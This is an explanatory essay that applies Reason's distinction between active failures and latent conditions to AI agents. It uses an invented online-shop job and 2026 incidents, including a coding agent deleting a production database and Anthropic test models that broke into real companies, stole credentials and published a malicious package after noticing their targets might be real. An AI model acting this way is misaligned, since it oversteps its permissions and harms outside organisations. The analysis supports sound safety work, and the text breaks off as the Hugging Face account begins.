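# Latent conditions and active failures in the actions of AI agents

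## What are active failures and latent conditions?

Active failures and latent conditions are two ways people's actions contribute to accidents. An active failure is an error or rule violation that does harm immediately, such as a nurse injecting the wrong drug. A latent condition is a weakness that an earlier decision or action has left in a system. It does no harm until a local event or state of affairs triggers it. The psychologist James Reason set out the distinction in 1990 to explain disasters in nuclear plants, ships, railways and spacecraft. People who work on safety in aviation, medicine and other industries have since adopted it.

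An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as running code, changing files or calling other services. A program that only answers questions leaves any action to the reader. An agent repairing software opens and edits files, runs tests and may put the new version into service. It can cause immediate damage, for example by deleting a database, and it can also leave a weakness in the code that nobody encounters for a year. Reason's terms, however, come from the study of people in organisations with managers, crews and maintenance departments.

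### Reason's two definitions

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, started from several disasters of the 1980s, including the gas leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the reactor explosion at Chernobyl and the fire at King's Cross station in London. Each happened in a system with elaborate defences. A defence is anything meant to stop a hazard from doing harm, such as an alarm, a physical barrier, an automatic shutdown or a second person who checks. No single mistake could get through all of these defences, so several causes had to combine, and many of them had been in place long before anyone noticed a problem. Reason later called such events organisational accidents.

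Reason defined active failures as "those errors and violations having an immediate adverse effect", and associated them with people who act directly on the system, such as control room staff, ships' crews, train drivers and pilots. Latent failures, his term at the time for latent conditions, are decisions or actions whose damaging consequences may lie dormant for a long time and become evident only when they combine with local triggers to breach the system's defences. Possible triggers include technical faults, unusual system states and active failures. The defining feature of latent failures is that they are in the system well before a recognisable accident sequence begins. Reason thought them most likely to come from people far from the controls, such as designers, senior decision makers, regulators, managers and maintenance staff.

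*Good and bad reasons*, a 2020 history of Reason's models by Larouzee and Le Coze, reports that he distinguished errors from violations. An error occurs when a planned sequence of activities misses its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. A violation is a voluntary departure from a rule, whether from habit, because the job is hard to do otherwise, or with intent to harm. Reason's interest in the subject began one afternoon in the early 1970s, when he was making tea while a howling cat demanded to be fed, and he put a large spoonful of cat food into the teapot. He noticed that the slip was not random, because he had been doing two similar activities side by side. He held for the rest of his career that the surroundings shape the error.

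### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry with bow doors for loading vehicles, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with those doors open. The ship flooded and capsized. The formal report of September 1987 confirmed 188 deaths, while the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's page *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* gives the death toll as 193.

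The ship sailed with its doors open, an oversight that Reason describes as the product of a "bizarre combination" of active failures. Its effect was immediate. The latent conditions were an overworked, short-handed crew and strong management pressure to keep to a tight schedule for docking at Dover. Someone ashore had created these conditions, and they had presumably been present on earlier crossings that ended well. The trigger was the ship's trim, the angle at which it sat in the water from end to end. The bow was low that evening because an unusually high tide had coincided with docking facilities that did not suit the ship.

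The trim is hard to put in a single category. Someone had decided to run this ferry from that berth, and the mismatch between them, like the shortage of crew, was present before the accident, though it became a problem only at high tide. Reason classes the trim as an unusual system state, which is fair enough for the evening in question, but a fuller classification would list the berth among the latent conditions and leave only the tide as the trigger.

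Reason holds that in accidents like this one each cause is necessary and none is sufficient, though he does not argue this for each factor in the Herald accident. The claim is easy to accept for the open doors, because a low bow would hardly have mattered with the doors shut. It is harder to accept for the schedule, because a crew with time to spare can also forget to close a door. Schedule pressure probably made the oversight more likely without being strictly necessary for it, and many of the factors called latent conditions likewise only make an accident more likely.

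### The nuclear-industry data

A single ferry accident is weak evidence for a general claim about accidents, so Reason also used data from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collects event reports from member utilities in the United States and abroad. In 1985 the Institute published an analysis of 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. The Institute's analysts identified 387 root causes, just over two per event, and attributed 52% of them to human performance, 33% to deficient design, 7% to deficient manufacturing, 3% to external causes and 5% to other or unknown causes. Within human performance, faulty procedures or paperwork made up the largest group, at 43%. Gaps in knowledge or training accounted for 18%, departures from procedure for 16%, poor planning and scheduling for 10%, and miscommunication for 6%. Supervision, policy and other causes made up the remaining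 7%.

Reason concluded that people had created at least 92% of the root causes, the sum of human performance, design and manufacturing. He also concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total, while most causes went back to maintenance or to decisions by managers and the organisation. He adds that two independent studies of nuclear plants found that maintenance errors played a major role, and that omissions, steps that someone failed to carry out, were the largest single category of human problem.

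He does not show how he arrived at 8%. It is most likely the share for failure to follow procedures, since 16% of 52% is 8.3%. If so, the figure attributes only breaches of procedure to operators. Adding all of the lack of knowledge and miscommunication would raise their share to about 21%. That is still a clear minority, so the conclusion holds, but the striking contrast between 8% and the rest depends partly on which causes are attributed to operators.

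The Institute's figures also call for caution because what counts as a root cause depends on where the analyst stops investigating. Larouzee and Le Coze record Reason's own observation that the deeper an investigation goes, the more it focuses on latent factors. A search for root causes will therefore tend, almost by design, to shift attention away from the operator. The figures do support a more modest claim, that analysts of well-defended plants usually found latent factors when they looked beyond the operator's actions.

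### Resident pathogens

Reason had studied medicine for two years before he turned to psychology, and he took his central image from it. Latent conditions are like the "resident pathogens" in a human body, which cause disease only when they combine with outside factors such as stress or toxic substances. Like cancer or heart disease, an accident in a defended system has no single cause. From this Reason derived five general assumptions:

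1. The likelihood of an accident depends on the total number of latent conditions in the system, its stock. Every system has some. The more there are, the greater the chance that a given set will meet exactly the triggers it needs.
2. The more complex, interactive, tightly coupled and opaque a system is, the more latent conditions it will hold. (Tight coupling means that a disturbance in one part passes quickly to the next.) Simpler systems probably need fewer of them to have an accident, because they have fewer defences.
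3. The higher a person's position in an organisation, the greater the opportunity to create latent conditions.
4. Nobody can foresee all the local triggers, although people could and should anticipate some. Latent conditions, by contrast, are open to assessment in advance by anyone with adequate access and knowledge of the system.
5. Safety specialists would therefore do better to look for latent conditions and neutralise them than to concentrate, as they mostly had, on preventing active failures.

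The practical advice at the end of the list is useful to a safety specialist only if people can find latent conditions beforehand. Reason recognized this and criticized his own idea more harshly than many who later borrowed it. He wrote that the metaphor was "far from being a workable theory" and that its terms were "still unacceptably vague".

Reason assumes that the likelihood of an accident is a function of the total number of latent conditions, but he does not say which function. The paper also gives no unit for counting them, so undermanning on a ferry could count as one latent condition, one per ship, or one per shift. The total also counts trivial and serious weaknesses equally.

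Reason also compared the pathogen metaphor to accident proneness theory, which held that some people are by nature more liable to accidents than others. That theory collapsed when researchers found that the people with unusually many accidents kept changing from one period to the next, and when attempts to identify an accident-prone personality found almost nothing. Reason expected the pathogen metaphor to fail too if investigators could identify latent conditions only in hindsight, in relation to one particular accident. To prevent this, researchers would need to find general indicators of a system's health, comparable to a white cell count or a blood pressure reading, and show that they track accident liability across many kinds of system. He proposed this as work for the field, and the 1990 paper does not include such evidence.

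### From the boardroom to the unsafe act

The paper contains a scheme for tracing how a decision at the top of an organisation becomes a mistake at the bottom. The scheme began in a pub in 1987, when Reason was stuck on the book he was writing and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall was staying with him. Larouzee and Le Coze quote Reason's recollection that Wreathall began to draw overlapping planes on a paper napkin and that Reason "put in the holes". Wreathall's planes stood for what a healthy organisation needs, on the reasoning that we have to know what should go right before we can say what went wrong.

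Production has five elements. Decision makers, meaning the system's architects and senior executives, set the goals and divide up money, equipment, people and time. Line managers carry out the strategy in their own departments, such as operations, training, maintenance and finance. Preconditions are what good work requires, namely reliable equipment of the right kind and a skilled, alert and motivated workforce. Productive activities are the coordinated work of people and machines. Defences protect people and property when that work involves hazards.

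Each element can fail in its own way. On the Herald, an executive decision to favour a fast turnaround would count as a fallible decision at the top. Reason's examples of how such a decision affects line management include undermanning and poor scheduling. Overwork and time pressure are then the defective preconditions, and sailing with the doors open is the unsafe act. Reason also cites the open doors as a case of operators unintentionally disabling a defence.

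Reason argues that decision makers need not be careless to make decisions that weaken safety. Production and safety are compatible in the long run but compete for resources in the short run, when production has the advantage. Money spent on output has fairly certain results, while money spent on safety may have no visible result, because accidents depend heavily on chance. Good production figures arrive quickly and are pleasant to read. News about safety is intermittent, mostly bad, often misleading, and perhaps only compelling after a major accident. Managers can also explain away a poor safety record by blaming careless operators and pointing to the safety devices they have already bought.

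A weakness at one level can cause several problems at the next, and each problem can have several causes. Poor training, for example, can lead to high workload, time pressure, a wrong sense of the hazards, ignorance of the system or low morale, and any of these can also come from several other departments. Reason described these links using the philosophical terms "type" and "token", which Patrick Hudson of the University of Leiden had been the first to apply to accidents. A type is a general kind of weakness, and its tokens are the single instances it produces. Deficient training is a type, and one crew's ignorance of one valve is a token of it. That ignorance is in turn a type, whose tokens are the particular mistakes the crew makes.

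The distinction between types and tokens matters when deciding what to repair. Correcting a type removes, in principle, a whole class of tokens, whereas a rule against the exact mistake that caused the last accident addresses only one of an almost unlimited and largely unforeseeable supply. Reason called working on tokens "tokenism" and thought it futile, except for unsafe acts that fall into a recognisable group, such as not wearing protective equipment. He also accepted that some unsafe acts will happen whatever anyone does, so defences remain necessary.

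### The Swiss cheese picture

Reason redrew the planes several times during the 1990s. The version that became famous came from a suggestion by Rob Lee, then head of the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation in Canberra, who was reminded of Swiss cheese by the round holes in an early drawing. In 2000, Reason used the image in *Human error*, an article in the *British Medical Journal*, to explain his ideas to doctors, who knew less about the subject than engineers and pilots did.

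Each slice of cheese is a layer of defence. Some layers are engineered, like alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others rely on people, like surgeons and pilots, or on procedures. Ideally every slice would be whole, but in practice slices have holes that constantly open, close and move. A hole in one slice normally causes no harm because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard reach a victim.

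The holes have two sources. Active failures open them briefly, as when an operator switches off a safety system. Latent conditions can open them for years, and Reason's examples are alarms that nobody trusts, procedures that nobody can follow, and flaws in design or construction. Latent conditions also provoke errors by creating workplace problems such as time pressure, understaffing, poor equipment, fatigue and inexperience. The Herald's schedule provoked error in this way. An alarm with a dead battery doesn't provoke errors, but it leaves a hole because it won't sound in a fire.

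In a 2000 article, Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which one can swat one at a time while more keep coming, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. In his 1990 paper, researchers still had to establish whether latent conditions could be found in advance. The 2000 article states flatly that people can identify and remedy them before an adverse event, but it does not give the general indicators Reason had once asked for.

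Larouzee and Le Coze point out that the article's text separates active failures from latent conditions, but its diagram shows only holes and so loses the distinction. They cite a 2005 study by Perneger, who showed the picture without any text to health professionals already comfortable with it. Only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. Safety researchers have made other objections, mainly that the picture is too linear and too general. Reason replied that he had never meant it as a scientific model that an experiment could refute.

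### Why "failure" became "condition"

During the 1990s Reason replaced the terms "latent failures" and "latent errors" with "latent conditions". He did so on the advice of Wreathall, who explained in a 2014 interview with Larouzee and Le Coze's team that a decision can introduce a weakness into a system without being an error itself. Reason made the same point to medical readers, writing that such decisions "may be mistaken, but they need not be".

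His 1990 paper already had a good example, though he did not use it for this purpose. Plants add safety devices in layers, and each addition is sensible. Together they make the system opaque to its operators, who spend most of their time watching a process they no longer handle directly. When something unusual happens, the operators understand their own plant less well than they need to, even though nobody made a mistake. The term "latent condition" describes this state of the system without implying that someone was at fault, as "latent failure" would.

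Reason's other correction, made by 1993, added a separate path that leads straight from management decisions to the defences. In his 1990 scheme, the effects of a bad decision passed through departments and working conditions until somebody at the controls did something unsafe. Larouzee and Le Coze trace the change to his reading of accident reports, and name Challenger, the space shuttle that broke up shortly after launch in January 1986. Reason had earlier listed the unusual cold of the night before among the local triggers. The cold could combine with the existing weakness without a mistake by any pilot or controller. In 2008 he wrote that unsafe acts at the front line are common in such accidents but "not essential".

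A stricter reader might call the managers' decision to launch after that cold night an active failure, even though they worked in offices, because it had its effect within hours. The example is open to dispute because Reason uses two criteria. In 1990 he defined active failures by timing, as failures whose harm is immediate. In 2000 he defined them by position, as the unsafe acts of people "in direct contact with the patient or system".

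The two criteria, how soon a failure takes effect and whether the person responsible works directly on the system, usually agree, since a pilot's slip has an immediate effect and happens at the controls. They conflict for maintenance staff, who work directly on the machine. Reason nevertheless counted them in 1990 among the likeliest sources of latent failures, because a badly fitted part may hold for months. Chernobyl is also hard to classify. In 2000 Reason cited the operators' switching off of successive safety systems, in breach of plant procedures, as an active failure. But in 1990 he had noted that the test plan required them to switch off the emergency core cooling. On that step, the operators were following a plan that had weakened the reactor's defences before their shift began.

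An AI agent with permission to change a live system resembles the maintenance worker more than the pilot. It works directly on the system in almost everything it does, but any harm may come a second or a year later. That direct contact is therefore little help in telling whether the agent has committed an active failure or created a latent condition.

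## How can an AI agent's actions be sorted into the two kinds?

What follows from an agent's action is a better guide. Four questions, built on Reason's 1990 criterion of timing, settle most cases:

1. Did harm follow without any further event?
2. What weakness does the action leave in the system?
3. Which defence does that weakness impair?
4. What event or state would turn the weakness into harm?

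If the answer to the first question is yes, the action is an active failure. If no harm followed but the last three questions have answers, the agent has created a latent condition. Some errors are neither. For example, an agent that tries to delete the wrong file, is blocked by a permission limit and carries on has done no harm and left no weakness behind. The last three questions are worth asking even when the first answer is yes, because an action can do harm and also leave a weakness.

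### A nightly job

Suppose an online shop runs a job at one o'clock every night to copy the day's orders into its billing tables. A second job, the billing run, starts at four and sends out invoices from those tables. The copying job has a time limit of two hours. Orders have grown, and on busy nights the job now reaches the limit, undoes its work and stops, so some invoices go out a day late. A manager tells an AI agent to stop the job from timing out and gives it write access to the whole database, the job's settings and the runbook, the instructions that on-call staff follow when something goes wrong at night.

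The agent does four things. It finds a large table whose name begins with "tmp", mistakes it for scratch data (data that a program can delete and recreate) and deletes it to free up space. The table was the shop's record of approved refunds, some still unpaid. The agent gives the job administrator rights so that the job can take priority over other work. It raises the time limit from two hours to six. Its trial runs set off an alarm that sounds whenever the job is still running at three o'clock, so the agent writes in the runbook that staff can ignore this alarm. The next night the job finishes at ten past three, and the manager closes the request.

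| Action | Harm without a further event? | Weakness left | Defence weakened | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the refunds table | Yes: the list of money owed is gone | None so far | None so far | None needed |
| Gives the job administrator rights | No | A fault in the job can now change or erase anything in the database | The permission limit | A bug in a later version of the job, or an intruder who obtains its password |
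| Raises the time limit to six hours | No | The job can still be running when the billing run starts | The gap between the two jobs | A night with far more orders than usual, such as month-end |
| Writes that staff can ignore the alarm | No | Staff will disregard a true warning | The alarm and the person who answers it | The first night on which the alarm matters |

The time limit is the least obvious entry. Whoever chose two hours may only have wanted to keep a stuck job from running all day. By chance, the limit also kept the copying job from overlapping with the billing run, although no document described it as a safeguard. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a reference vocabulary for how computer systems fail, calls this kind of protection unintentional redundancy and remarks that it is difficult if not impossible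 to build a system without any redundancy. An agent can easily remove such a protection because nothing marks it as one, so the question about defences has to include accidental ones.

The longer limit would also pass an ordinary test, since a trial in the middle of the month wouldn't show the overlap with the billing run. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault elusive when nobody can systematically reproduce the conditions that activate it, and one of their examples is a fault that appears only when the load on a system exceeds a certain level. They think most of the faults that remain in large, complex software after development are elusive. The overlap is a mild example of an elusive fault, since anyone who thought to test at month-end could reproduce it.

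The runbook entry causes harm when a person follows it. On the last night of the month, the job is still copying orders at four o'clock. The person on call has heard the alarm, found the instruction in the runbook to do nothing, and gone back to bed, so the billing run sends out invoices from half-filled tables. Without the runbook entry, that person could have held the billing run back. With the old limit, the job would have stopped at three and the invoices would have been late but correct. It took both changes to produce the wrong invoices, which makes this a small organisational accident, and the agent made both in one session.

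### Dormancy and delay

The three weeks that may pass between the agent's change and the wrong invoices do not by themselves make the change a latent condition, because some harm starts at once and is only noticed later. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collects 547 safety failures that users of AI coding tools reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code and log problems. In one, a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up cloud services for a development dataset. Claude Code chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without warning the developer, who found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for services that should have cost about $30.

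The developer was losing money from the first month, with no further event needed, so the choice of database was an active failure that nobody noticed. Al Hasan and Biswas also treat the harm as immediate. They reserve the top score on their five-point severity scale for "immediate, irreversible harm" and give the wasted $2,400 as an example.

Checking whether anything gets worse between the action and its discovery helps tell the two kinds apart. In the cloud case, the loss grew every month, and cancelling the database after three months would have saved only about half the money. In the nightly job, nothing gets worse before month-end. The billing tables are complete well before four every night, and if the manager restored the old limit on the 30th, no wrong invoice would go out.

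Suppose instead that the agent had switched on detailed logging to find out why the job was slow, and had left it on. The log files grow every night, and after nine weeks they fill the disk and the database stops. Customers notice nothing until then, but this is a slow active failure, because the logs have been filling the disk since the first night and will stop the database if everyone carries on as usual.

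The terms used by Avižienis and colleagues fit this difference well. A fault is dormant until some input or condition, called the activation pattern, makes it active. An active fault produces an error, a wrong state inside the system, which may pass through several components before it reaches users as a failure. The filling disk is an error already on its way to users. The six-hour limit is a dormant fault, and its activation pattern is what this reference calls a trigger. The two need different kinds of search. An error on its way to users usually shows up as a rising number, such as a bill or disk usage, so an automatic threshold can catch it. A dormant fault produces no such number, so somebody has to look for the fault itself.

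The computing dependability term "latent error" can mislead readers of Reason. It means an error that is present but undetected, while Reason's latent conditions are dormant, whether or not anyone knows about them. If the shop listed the job's administrator rights as a known risk, the rights would still be a latent condition. Conversely, an active failure can go undetected for months, as the cloud bill did. The entry *Active Error (or Active Failure)* in the glossary of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes active errors as generally readily apparent, with pushing the wrong button as an example. That description suits a nurse or a pilot, who is usually there when the result appears, but it is a poor guide to an agent, whose session may be over before anyone looks at what it did.

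### Four positions an agent can hold

An agent is also affected by other people's decisions. Reason wrote that the inquiries into the Herald and the King's Cross fire found the people at the controls to be the "inheritors of system defects" that others had created. The agent in the example inherits several such defects. It has write access to an entire database, though its task called only for a change of settings. Its instruction does not mention the billing run, and someone long ago gave an important table a name that makes it look like junk. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classes such cases as unintentional harm, where a well-meaning operator misspecifies, misconfigures or over-scopes an agent, for instance with a mandate as broad as "resolve all complaints". "Stop the job from timing out" is also too broad, since an agent can satisfy it in ways that nobody wanted.

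Training can also leave defects in a model, which might, for example, have learned to finish a task when it should stop and ask. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that problems in how developers build an agent can cause entire classes of incidents. In Reason's terms, such a flaw is a type, and its tokens can appear wherever someone uses the same model.

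In the second position, the agent, like the pilot or the nurse, commits an active failure, here by deleting the table. In the third, it creates latent conditions, as it does with the rights, the time limit and the runbook.

An agent in the fourth position is itself a defence. Suppose the shop has another agent review every change, and it rejects the administrator rights but approves the six-hour limit because nobody has given it the billing schedule. The same four questions can be used to classify its mistake. Approving the longer limit lets a latent condition into the system, whereas approving the deletion would have contributed to an active failure. If the manager has stopped reading the changes because a reviewer exists, the manager has created another latent condition.

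Each of these positions describes a single action, so one agent can occupy all four in an afternoon. One agent's action can also affect what another agent does. If the shop later puts an agent on call at night, that agent will read the runbook's advice about the alarm with no sign that the advice came from mid-month trial runs.

### Hard cases

The deleted table is harder to sort than it first looked. Suppose the shop also checks every new refund request against that table, to catch customers who claim twice for the same order. The deletion wipes out the unpaid refunds, which is an immediate harm. It also leaves the check with no history to search, which causes no harm until the first repeat claim. So one action is an active failure and also creates a latent condition. The two effects should be sorted separately because they need separate repairs. Staff could re-enter the unpaid refunds from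 their emails and think the problem was fixed, while the check went on approving repeat claims on all the older orders.

The Chernobyl operators' acts were similarly somewhat of both kinds, since they removed defences and were also, in Reason's account, the immediate trigger of the explosion. The two kinds also differ roughly in how long their effects last. The holes that active failures open in defences soon close, whereas an agent's changes to settings and permissions tend to stay until someone reverses them.

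A second difficulty arises when the agent's choice was right at the time. Suppose the billing run originally started at eight in the morning, so a six-hour limit was safe, but three months later the finance department moved the run to four. Neither choice was an error given the information available, and the weakness comes from their combination, so counting the agent's mistakes would not reveal it. The four questions can still be answered because none of them is about fault, and the answers point to the later change as the one that introduced the weakness.

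The sorting questions are much easier to answer after an accident, when anyone who knows how it happened can name the trigger. Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004) make a similar point in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, arguing that latent conditions are often present all the time and that only the accident reveals them as dangerous. One of their examples is an accident involving the windscreen of a BAC 1-11 airliner, where Reason and his co-authors had listed insufficient stocks and poorly labelled stock drawers among the latent failings. Few people would have picked out the drawers before the accident. Asking the questions when the agent acts, before anyone knows the outcome, keeps hindsight out of the answers. I doubt that this solves the whole problem, because an imaginative reviewer can think of a trigger for almost any change, and somebody still has to judge which triggers the system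 is likely to meet.

The answer can also depend on where the system's boundary lies. If the system is only the copying job, raising the limit was a successful repair, because the job now finishes and its copy is correct. The weakness appears only when the system also includes the billing run. Avižienis and colleagues describe how one system's failure reaches the next as an external fault, so the people responsible for billing would see their own job behave normally on bad data.

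Moving the boundary can even change an active failure into a latent condition. Suppose the deleted table had held last year's tax figures, which the accountants open once a year. The deletion is an active failure for the people who run the database, who lose data at once, but a latent condition for the company as a whole, which suffers no harm until the accountants need the figures. In the meantime a backup could restore them, but if the company keeps backups for only thirty days, the loss becomes permanent on the thirty-first, probably without anyone knowing. Both classifications are defensible, so whoever sorts the action should first fix the boundary, and it should be wide enough to include the people who would bear the harm.

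### How the agent came to err

The four questions concern what an action leads to, while the framework of Ezell and colleagues covers why the agent took it. They start from an incident and look for a chain of causes in three categories. System factors stay the same from one use to another: the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available in a particular use. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, makes decisions or executes an action. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe behaviour, without assuming that agents have human-like minds.

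Under this framework, the agent's mistake in the deletion was an error of understanding, because it drew a conclusion about the table from its name alone. The contextual factors were a vague task and more access than the task required. An investigator might also look for a system factor, such as feedback in training that rewarded finishing tasks over asking questions. In response, the shop can cut the access, and the developer can change the training. The categories sometimes overlap, and Ezell and colleagues advise using the one that best helps identify a remedy.

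Much of what an agent inherits fits under system and contextual factors, and the cognitive error belongs to the active failure. The latent conditions that an agent creates have no corresponding category. An investigator could record both the deletion and the six-hour limit as poor inferences by an agent with a vague task and too much access, and the entries would not show that the deletion did its damage immediately while the limit would do none until month-end.

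The framework can also cover these weaknesses. Ezell and colleagues say that it applies to hazards, which, using the OECD's definition, are events, circumstances or series of events that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. A job with needless administrator rights is such a circumstance, so an investigator could use the framework to explain how the agent came to grant those rights. But the framework has no category for the defence that the rights weaken or for the trigger.

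Ezell and colleagues' main example of cognitive errors shows the gap. A coding assistant has to add payments to a web application using Stripe, a payment service. It could make an observation error by overlooking an existing endpoint (an address at which the application receives requests) and planning a duplicate. It could make an understanding error by misunderstanding subscriptions and writing no code for charging customers again each period. It could make a decision-making error by building its own form for card details when Stripe's ready-made one carries less security risk, or an execution error by leaving out error handling.

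All four are latent conditions, because none of them does harm when the assistant writes the code. The duplicate matters when a developer corrects only one copy, the missing charges when the first subscription comes up for renewal, the form when a thief attacks it, and the missing error handling when a payment fails. The example covers only how the assistant came to make the four.

Most later work adds detail on the same side. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) locates failures at particular stages of an agent's work, which it says older taxonomies of software faults and errors do not do. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) requires each record to include information about the agent's mechanism, which general databases of AI incidents do not. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) is closer to the second half of the sorting test. It adapts failure-mode analysis, an engineering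 method for listing the ways a system can fail, and pairs each failure mode with its causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls against it. It also names human and organisational conditions, including unclear escalation paths and weak change control, that affect whether anyone detects and contains a technical failure. These are latent conditions, though the paper does not call them that. The signals column would be hard to fill in for the six-hour limit, which gives no signal on an ordinary night.

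Ezell and colleagues describe cognitive errors as the causes closest to the incident, which is true of the deletion. On the night of the wrong invoices, however, the closest human act was a staff member ignoring an alarm, as the runbook instructed. The agent had finished its work weeks before. An investigator could use the framework to explain the agent's part only after discovering that an agent had written the runbook entry.

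## What do recent agent incidents show when sorted this way?

The causes of a real incident, unlike those in the invented online shop example, have to be reconstructed from logs, company statements and press reports. Three incidents from 2026 have enough public detail to separate the weaknesses that already existed from what the agents did: the loss of a small company's database, a set of break-ins during Anthropic's security tests, and the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing.

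### A deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms and similar businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. A coding agent deleted the company's live production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, removed the database and its backups in nine seconds.

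*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's task as routine work on staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent used an access token that PocketOS had obtained for managing domain names, but the token also allowed the deletion of production data. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the token was long-lived and that the agent found it on disk.

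The deletion was an active failure, and at least three latent conditions preceded it. The token had far more permissions than its purpose required. Railway's API carried out deletions immediately and irreversibly, although a person who deleted the same thing on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. A single API request could also delete both the data and its backups.

Instant deletion was not necessarily a mistake when Railway chose it. Abdelwahab explains that the API had always worked that way and automated release scripts relied on it. A script deletes what its author told it to delete, so a delay would have added little. The same behaviour became dangerous once the caller could decide what to delete. Reason preferred "condition" to "failure" because of weaknesses like this.

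The trigger seems to have been an ordinary task given to an agent that could read the token. There was nothing like Zeebrugge's high tide that day. PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent, and afterwards the agent produced what Crane calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since the agent wrote it later in answer to a question, but it does show that the rules were in its context. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition in a prompt is a request that the agent weighs against other requests, whereas a real boundary is one it cannot cross.

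One defence worked, though late. Tom's Hardware quotes Crane's 27 April announcement that Railway had recovered the data, so the rental businesses' loss lasted days but could have been permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

Wang and colleagues describe a similar accident at Amazon in December 2025. An engineer assigned a bug to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which inherited the engineer's elevated access and so bypassed the two-person approval normally required for production changes. Kiro decided to delete and recreate an environment, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was down for about thirteen hours. In Reason's terms, access broader than the task needs is the type, and the PocketOS access token and Kiro's permissions are two instances, or tokens, of it. Removing the PocketOS access token would not have prevented the Amazon outage.

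### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic uses capture-the-flag exercises to test how well its Claude models can attack computer systems. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on a test network to retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), the prompt told the model that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. But some of the machines were connected to the internet without either Anthropic or Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, knowing, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

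In July, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 earlier runs. It found that in six of them a model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in all. The earliest incidents dated from April.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a package containing malicious code to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, including a scanner at a security company. The model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining run, an internal research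 model that could not reach its simulated target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application.

All three incidents depended on the open connection, because without it the models could not have reached any real target. The sentence in the prompt is more like the Herald's docking schedule. It would have been true and harmless on a sealed network, but on an open one it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks a correct prompt might have changed the models' behaviour, but makes no stronger claim.

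For Opus 4.7 and the research model, the trigger was a simulated target that the model could not reach. This evidently was rare or seldom led to an incident, because only six of 141,006 runs had one, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had an open connection, so the rate among those that did may have been a good deal higher.

Some of the latent conditions were in other organisations. The models got in by ordinary means such as weak passwords, and Anthropic believes the security company's scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. Neither Anthropic nor the victims could have known about both the open connection and the victims' passwords.

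The break-ins were active failures that nobody noticed for as long as three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached when it published its account had not detected anything. The intruder had the data from the first day, so only the discovery of the harm was delayed, as with the cloud bill that a developer discovered after six months. Each theft of credentials also left a latent condition, because a copied password works until somebody changes it.

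Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before testing began, monitoring the logs live and reading the transcripts more closely afterwards could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It had switched off the classifiers that block misuse in its public models because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package, but only after the fifteen systems had run it.

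The models could also have acted as a defence by stopping when signs appeared that their targets were real. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually identified the systems as real in its written reasoning but continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then returned to the view that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' date was 2026. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled cases prove little about which models behave better.

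Anthropic considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that reading, but the sorting partly supports it, because closing one connection would have prevented all the incidents. The models still played a significant part. Even with the connection open, a model that stopped at the first good evidence would have done much less damage in the Opus 4.7 runs, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

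### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack and, on the same day, a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, studied the agents' transcripts separately in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI, focused on the period from 7 to 13 July, and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their text, but they say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

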